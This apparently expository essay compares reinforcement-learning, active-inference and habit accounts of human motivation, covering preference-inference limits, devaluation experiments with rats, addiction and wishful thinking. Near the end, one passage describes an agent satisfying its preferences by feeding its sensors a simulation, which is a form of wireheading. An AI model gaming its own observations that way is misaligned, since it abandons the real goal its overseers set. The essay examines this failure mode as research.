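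*The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested curiosity more directly. A safe path always gave 6 apples, while a risky path averaged 9.6 in one context and 2.4 in the other. People could give up one apple to find out which context applied, and most did. But someone who knew these odds and cared only about apples would do the same, because taking the risky path only in the good context yields an average of 6.8 apples per round after subtracting the one given up, compared with 6 otherwise. Active inference outperformed only simple reinforcement learning models with no parameter for curiosity, which is a fairly easy comparison to win.

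*The Dopaminergic Midbrain Encodes the Expected Certainty about Desired Outcomes* compares a model in which people value only expected utility with one in which they also value variety among outcomes, the feature that made the lever player sometimes prefer the worse lever. The evidence consistently favoured the model with variety across people, but that model was only slightly more accurate, and the expected-utility model it was compared with wasn't a learning model.

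These comparisons test only which theory better describes the player as a whole, because none includes an active inference agent with a reinforcement learner inside it. The repeated errors that Collins found are a problem for both theories. Her participants knew that feedback was truthful and that the right keys stayed the same, so a perfect reasoner would never press the same wrong key twice for one picture. To reproduce these errors, an active inference model would need forgetting and a habit process tied to each picture. The model used by Gijsen and colleagues already includes fading beliefs and a habit term, but that term only favours the symbol the person chose in the previous round.

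## Reading human behaviour as a mixture of reward-driven and inference-driven processes

Neither pure reinforcement learning nor pure active inference fits human choices very well, so an account of human motivation probably has to combine several processes. The main proposals differ on which process is basic and how the others arose.

### Five pictures of human motivation

| Picture | Basic design | Source of RL-like behaviour |
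|---|---|---|
| Leventov | An inference agent | A reinforcement learner that may have arisen inside it |
| Byrnes | A model-based reinforcement learner | The design itself, which comes from the genes |
| Turner | A reinforcement learner that mostly values things other than reward | Past rewards, which strengthened the thoughts that led to them |
| Wang and colleagues | Two reinforcement learners | A dopamine-driven learner and the prefrontal learner it trains |
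| No RL part | Memory and habit, perhaps with planning | Remembered results guide choices, and repetition makes them habitual |

In a comment on Turner's work, Leventov described active inference agents as having only beliefs, including beliefs about what kind of person they are, and acting to make those beliefs true. For example, someone who firmly believes that they run every morning will go running. On this view, the brain chemicals associated with reward regulate learning and changes of belief.

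*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes Byrnes's picture as an agent with desires and a little demon that edits them. The demon stands for the learning rule. If the agent gives a plan 10 points of desire but the plan brings a reward of −5, the learning rule makes whatever the agent was thinking about less desirable. The agent's model of the world learns separately, from errors in predicting what the agent will sense.

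Byrnes doesn't think one reward signal could train a whole brain. In *Reward Is Not Enough*, he gives the example of a young bird learning to sing. The part of its brain that produces the song should get more reward when the song sounds better, but the part that decides how long to practise should get more reward for practising when the song sounds worse, because a bad singer needs more practice.

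Turner developed his picture with Quintin Pope. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a person whose reward system activates when a friend smiles. The activation strengthens the thoughts that came before it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Pope and Turner call the resulting influence on decisions a *shard*, and it becomes active in situations like those that formed it. The person ends up caring about the friend rather than the reward.

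Byrnes mostly agrees. He distinguishes a weak drive for reward (wanting more of it, other things being equal) from a strong one (wanting nothing else), and thinks almost everyone has only the weak drive. One reason is that children learn early that sweets predict a reward. When they later learn that certain brain signals predict the same reward, there is no prediction error left to make those signals desirable.

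A critic of Turner objected that so much besides RL goes on in human brains that we can learn little about RL agents from people's lack of interest in reward. Byrnes answered that the code for a model-based RL agent also contains a lot besides RL, including a world model that learns by prediction, and that he would still call such a system an RL agent. Much of the disagreement between Byrnes and Leventov is also about what to call a system. If a system predicts its observations and also learns values, one of them could call it a reinforcement learner and the other an inference agent with an RL part. They do disagree about one fact, which is whether the value learner is there from birth, as Byrnes thinks, or emerges, as Leventov says in a footnote.

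### What a complete record of choices leaves open

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can learn about the preferences of someone who isn't fully rational. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns R into a policy π and includes all the person's biases. The observer sees only π, and any pair with p(R) = π fits it perfectly.

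Suppose someone presses the button on a snack machine every time they pass it, hungry or full. At least three pairs fit.

| Planner | Reward for pressing | Reward for walking past | Why the person presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | They want to press and do what they want most |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | They hate pressing and do what they want least |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | They want nothing, and the planner produces this policy whatever the reward |

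The rational and anti-rational planners behave identically because one maximises a reward and the other minimises its negative. More generally, for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy, so the policy alone cannot rule out any reward function. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

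Researchers who work on *inverse reinforcement learning*, inferring rewards from behaviour, already knew of milder ambiguities, such as the scale of the rewards, which doesn't affect what the person prefers. Perfect fits are also easy to find. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an observer can always set the reward for an action to the logarithm of its probability. If a person presses 90% of the time, pressing gets ln 0.9 ≈ −0.11 and walking past gets ln 0.1 ≈ −2.30. A model that chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward then matches the 90% exactly, without explaining why the person presses.

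All five pictures have the same problem. An observer who sees only choices can describe a habit as a desire to repeat an action, or as an active inference agent's preference for observing another press.

### Whether simplicity can decide

Scientists usually choose the simplest of several competing explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help here. They measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Applying the planner to the reward in any pair that fits produces the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. A program that outputs the policy also needs only a few more instructions to output any of the three pairs in the table, so all three are close to the simplest possible.

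They also argue, without a proof, that a sensible account of a person is more complex because it would have to say how strong each bias is. In one experiment, thinking of the last digits of their social security number changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy includes this behaviour but doesn't mark it as a mistake. People's judgements about what counts as a mistake vary between cultures and can vary within one person.

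One critic replied that this shows only that the sensible account is complex. It might still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, which comes from a complicated brain. The same reasoning, the critic added, would undermine physics, since someone could describe the universe as an empty starting state plus a "law" that lists every later event. Another commenter pointed out that separating goals from methods can make a description shorter. For example, when hockey teams change ends, an observer who knows their goals needs to update only one fact.

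In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong answers the comparison with physics by noting that rival theories with identical predictions do no harm there, because a physicist could use either equally well. But anyone who wants to help the person at the snack machine has to choose between accounts that fit the person's behaviour equally well. The helper should keep the machine stocked if the person loves pressing, but take it away if the person hates pressing.

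The critic is right that the argument about complexity has a gap, but the problem of reversed signs doesn't depend on it. Suppose each extra bit of program halves an account's probability, and the reversed account is three bits longer than the true one. If we consider only those two accounts, the reversed one has a probability of 1/9, or about 11%. Observing more choices won't change that figure, because both accounts predict every choice equally well.

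People can still judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions that don't come from observation, and call these *normative assumptions*. An obvious one is that people usually try to get what they want, which rules out the anti-rational planner. Armstrong later said that two bits of information would exclude all three pairs in the table, but that other pairs almost as bad would replace them.

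Looking inside the brain would help, but perhaps not enough. Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the brain would solve the problem, and guessed that it wouldn't without a way to translate the model into beliefs, preferences and biases. Armstrong thinks that someone who knows the whole algorithm still has to decide which parts to label as preferences. This is more of a problem for the goal reading than for the algorithm reading, as is the choice of where to draw an agent's boundary.

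### Four tests

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that if two possible worlds produce the same records but call for different actions, any method that uses only the records will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. More records don't change this, but experiments or reliable statements from the person can. For example, one person may press a snack machine's button for the snack and another because they like the click. Their records could look the same while the machine works, but emptying it could show who keeps pressing without the snack.

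We still need some normative assumption to interpret an experiment, because an anti-rational planner could imitate either person in every experiment. If we assume that people roughly do what they want, we can distinguish the main processes by changing the situation in four ways.

| Change | Planning | Stored values | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Devalue the outcome:* feed the person first, then test without giving any snacks | Presses less immediately | Keeps pressing at first | Keeps pressing |
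| *Break the link:* deliver snacks just as often without a press | Stops if pressing takes effort | Stops after learning that waiting pays as well | Keeps pressing |
| *Load memory:* give the person something else to remember | Gets worse | Choices still follow past payouts | Choices follow past choices |
| *Change beliefs:* say truthfully that the machine is empty | Stops immediately | Keeps pressing until enough presses have failed | Keeps pressing |

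In the first test, the experimenter withholds the snacks so that the person can't learn by eating them that they have become less pleasant. Any immediate change in behaviour must therefore come from what the person already knew. In the last test, the person's history of rewards stays the same and only a belief changes, as with the language models that Højmark and colleagues trained on invented documents.

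An active inference agent plans, so it should normally behave as the "planning" column predicts. Working memory can also change behaviour quickly. The choices people make when their working memory is overloaded help to distinguish a value learner from a habit, and Collins's data on repeated errors favour habit.

These tests identify which process controls a choice but not how that process arose. Byrnes, Leventov, and Wang and colleagues could all accept that an adult has both a planner and stored values. To find out whether one trained the other, and if so which, researchers would need to intervene during early training, using a method such as the one Wang and colleagues proposed. Leventov would probably give the tests little weight, because he considers observations from psychology unreliable and prefers work that maps neurobiology directly onto the mathematics of each theory.

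### Pressing for food when full

Suppose someone who has only ever used the snack machine when hungry comes back after a large meal. Pressing the button has a stored value of 0.9, but a snack is now worth −0.2 because it would make the person feel ill, and walking past is worth 0. A planner who takes the meal into account doesn't press. A value learner who eats every snack and has a learning rate of 0.1 presses 17 times before the stored value falls below zero. A habit gets stronger with every press, even though the snack is no longer worth eating.

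In Leventov's account, the person should stop as soon as they take their fullness into account. If they keep pressing, an inner learner may be in control, or their model of the world may not include how a snack feels on a full stomach.

Byrnes would expect the person to press but then lose interest in the snack. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, he proposes two routes from a bodily need to an action. In the first, a learned value scores plans by their resemblance to plans that worked out well before. This person has only pressed when hungry, so the learned value would still favour pressing. In the second, innate circuits compare specific bodily predictions, such as "I'm about to taste salt", with the body's present needs. These predictions fade within seconds if there is a delay or distraction, so they affect eating the snack more than pressing for it. If the person ate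 from the machine a few times when full, the learned value would start to depend on fullness.

In Turner's theory, how much the person presses depends on context. The person should press more at the familiar machine than at one that looks different, because rewards strengthened the action there. This prediction is rather loose, since hunger might be part of the context.

Under Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, the result depends on experience with other foods. Someone who has often eaten both when hungry and when full should have a prefrontal network that adjusts immediately, even at a new machine. Disabling that network should bring the pressing back.

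If no part of the brain runs RL, how hard it is to stop pressing depends more on the number of past presses than on how good the snacks were. A person who has pressed 500 times for dull crackers should find it harder to stop than one who has pressed 20 times for chocolate.

Bernard Balleine ran a version of this experiment with rats in 1992. Rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry still pressed it often when full, but did not open the flap to get the food. Rats trained while well fed and tested while hungry pressed slowly but often opened the flap. The smell of food behind the flap might explain this, but a 1995 study found more generally that rats needed previous experience of a food in their current state mainly when the food was several steps away, and much less when it was immediate.

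Byrnes's explanation fits these results best, although he developed it after seeing them. Habit alone does not easily explain them, because the hungry rats had practised opening the flap as well as pressing the lever, and a habit process should have preserved both.

Two experiments with salt water are hard to explain if rats rely only on stored values. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge showed rats a small stick that came out of the wall just before a spray of extremely salty water, and the rats learned to avoid the stick. The experimenters then injected the rats with chemicals that made them feel severely short of salt. Almost immediately, the rats went to the stick and gnawed it. They had never been short of salt before, so a learner that relied on stored values would have kept avoiding the stick. In *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats*, rats that were short of sodium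 likewise preferred a compartment where they had drunk salt water, while rats that weren't preferred one where they had drunk plain water. Reversing their need for sodium reversed the preference.

This looks like inference from a need and a known fact, but Anthony Dickinson and Balleine found that rats can fail at a very similar task. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When they were later thirsty instead of hungry, they pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, unless they had drunk sugar water when thirsty before. An agent that used everything its brain contained about thirst and sugar water would have pressed the lever more. Leventov could say that the rat's model connects salt with its need but doesn't connect sugar water with thirst, but that assumption fits both results only because it was chosen to fit them. Byrnes's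 explanation, that the salt arrived immediately and the sugar water took several steps, could at least be tested by lengthening the delay before the salt and checking whether the rats still approach the stick.

### Which part counts as the preference

The person at the machine may have a habit of pressing, a stored value that favours pressing, and a belief that another snack would make them ill. An observer who assumes that people do what they want will conclude that this person wants the snack. But if the person would press even after learning that the machine was empty, pressing is poor evidence that they want a snack.

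Kaj Sotala argues that the usual concept of preference can't define human values, and instead identifies values with mental representations that encode the brain's value function through context-dependent feelings. This definition includes stored value but excludes habits. A similar proposal, *Human preferences as RL critic values*, led to a dispute about heroin. Most people avoid it, but the brain's critic would probably rate it very highly if they tried it. One participant explained the avoidance as behaviour that the critic had shaped through other experiences. Another agreed and concluded that the critic determines behaviour except for errors of generalisation. But that would make avoiding heroin one of the errors, which is strange because nearly everyone endorses that choice. The proposal works better if it uses the critic's present evaluation of the plan rather than the one it would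 make after the drug had changed it.

Armstrong gives more weight to considered views. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* describes his proposal as starting with *partial preferences*, which are simple comparisons that a person makes in a certain context. The proposal sorts them by level and combines them from the top down, so a wish to be free of a craving could outrank the craving. But considered views are unstable too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions.

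Byrnes's account implies that a person may have no single preference ranking to find. Someone can want to get up early and also want to stay in bed. The same plan can seem attractive or unattractive depending on how they think about it, because the learning rule adjusts desires piecemeal and nothing makes them consistent.

Methods for inferring preferences can allow for some of this. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), Owain Evans and colleagues inferred an agent's preferences, false beliefs and biases together from its movements on a small grid. They asked impartial people to explain the same movements and compared the answers. This comparison is a sensible check if people's shared assumptions are the standard, but it can't show that those assumptions are correct.

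*Human irrationality* (2021) argues that a correct model of someone's irrationality reveals more about their rewards than perfectly rational behaviour would. For example, a rational person always takes the better of two snacks, however small the difference. A person who chooses somewhat at random might take it 60% of the time when the snacks are nearly equal and 95% when one is much better, so the error rate shows how strong the preference is. The paper also found that wrongly assuming rationality can be worse than making no inference. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) warns that any simple model of human behaviour will be partly wrong, and analyses how much error common methods can tolerate.

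If people learn by anything like RL, their early choices also reflect what they haven't yet found out. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches a learner improve. They prove that some methods can recover the learner's rewards under certain assumptions about how the learner improves, and that in other cases no method can guarantee this.

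### Addiction and wishful thinking

After Wang and colleagues published their network experiments, participants in an online discussion asked whether human brains contain learned optimisers that work against the rest of the person. One suggested addiction, obsessive-compulsive disorder and anorexia as possible cases, but wondered why such conflicts don't do far more damage if they are common. Another replied that the conflicts needn't look like damage, because almost any goal requires staying alive and getting resources. An optimiser with an unusual goal might therefore only make people's aims more varied.

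When one participant gave drugs and pornography as examples, another objected that these show a conflict between people and evolution, which is one level up. In that conflict, the learned optimiser is the whole brain, as in Hubinger and colleagues' analogy. Byrnes didn't find that term useful for learning within a lifetime and preferred "steered optimizer", meaning a single planner whose desires a learning rule keeps adjusting.

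Addiction probably has different explanations in different cases. A smoker who lights a cigarette without noticing is acting from habit, and a habit isn't an optimiser under Hubinger and colleagues' definition because it doesn't search. Someone who loses their supplier, finds another, raises the money and hides it all from their family is clearly planning. But the planner may be the same one that earlier decided to quit, now working with different desires. To show that there are two optimisers, researchers would need an intervention that stops the planning to get the drug and leaves the person's other planning intact.

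Wishful thinking raises a different problem because it involves beliefs. Byrnes imagines Ned, who wakes up on a camping trip to a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running at him. If this bad experience could adjust every part of Ned's brain to make such experiences rarer, he would become less keen on camping, but also less likely to open his eyes at a scuttling sound or to recognise a spider. Byrnes thinks brains mostly avoid this by training perception on prediction errors and keeping it separate from the main reward signal. Some wishful thinking would then occur where the separation is imperfect, even without a second optimiser.

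He believes that active inference makes the problem worse by putting desires and beliefs into one framework. The planning formula keeps the two apart, so an agent that uses it needn't believe whatever it would like to be true. But the agent's preferences are about observations, so an agent that prefers to observe paperclips could satisfy them by connecting its sensors to a simulation of paperclips.

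One contributor to the same forum suggests that inner conflict protects people from this kind of self-deception. In the contributor's example, Alice wants to feel successful, so she avoids applying to a prestigious university that might reject her. She also wants her friend to think well of her, and guilt about looking like a loser makes her apply after all. A reader replied that people want the real thing and don't want their feelings to drift too far from it. Under either explanation, a single planner could have both of Alice's motives.

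Byrnes describes conflicts within the brain. In his example, he knows that a narrow footbridge over a ravine is safe, but his brainstem reacts as if it weren't, and he turns back. But by his account, the brainstem runs innate circuits that hardly learn and don't plan, so this is a conflict between an optimiser and something much more like a thermostat.
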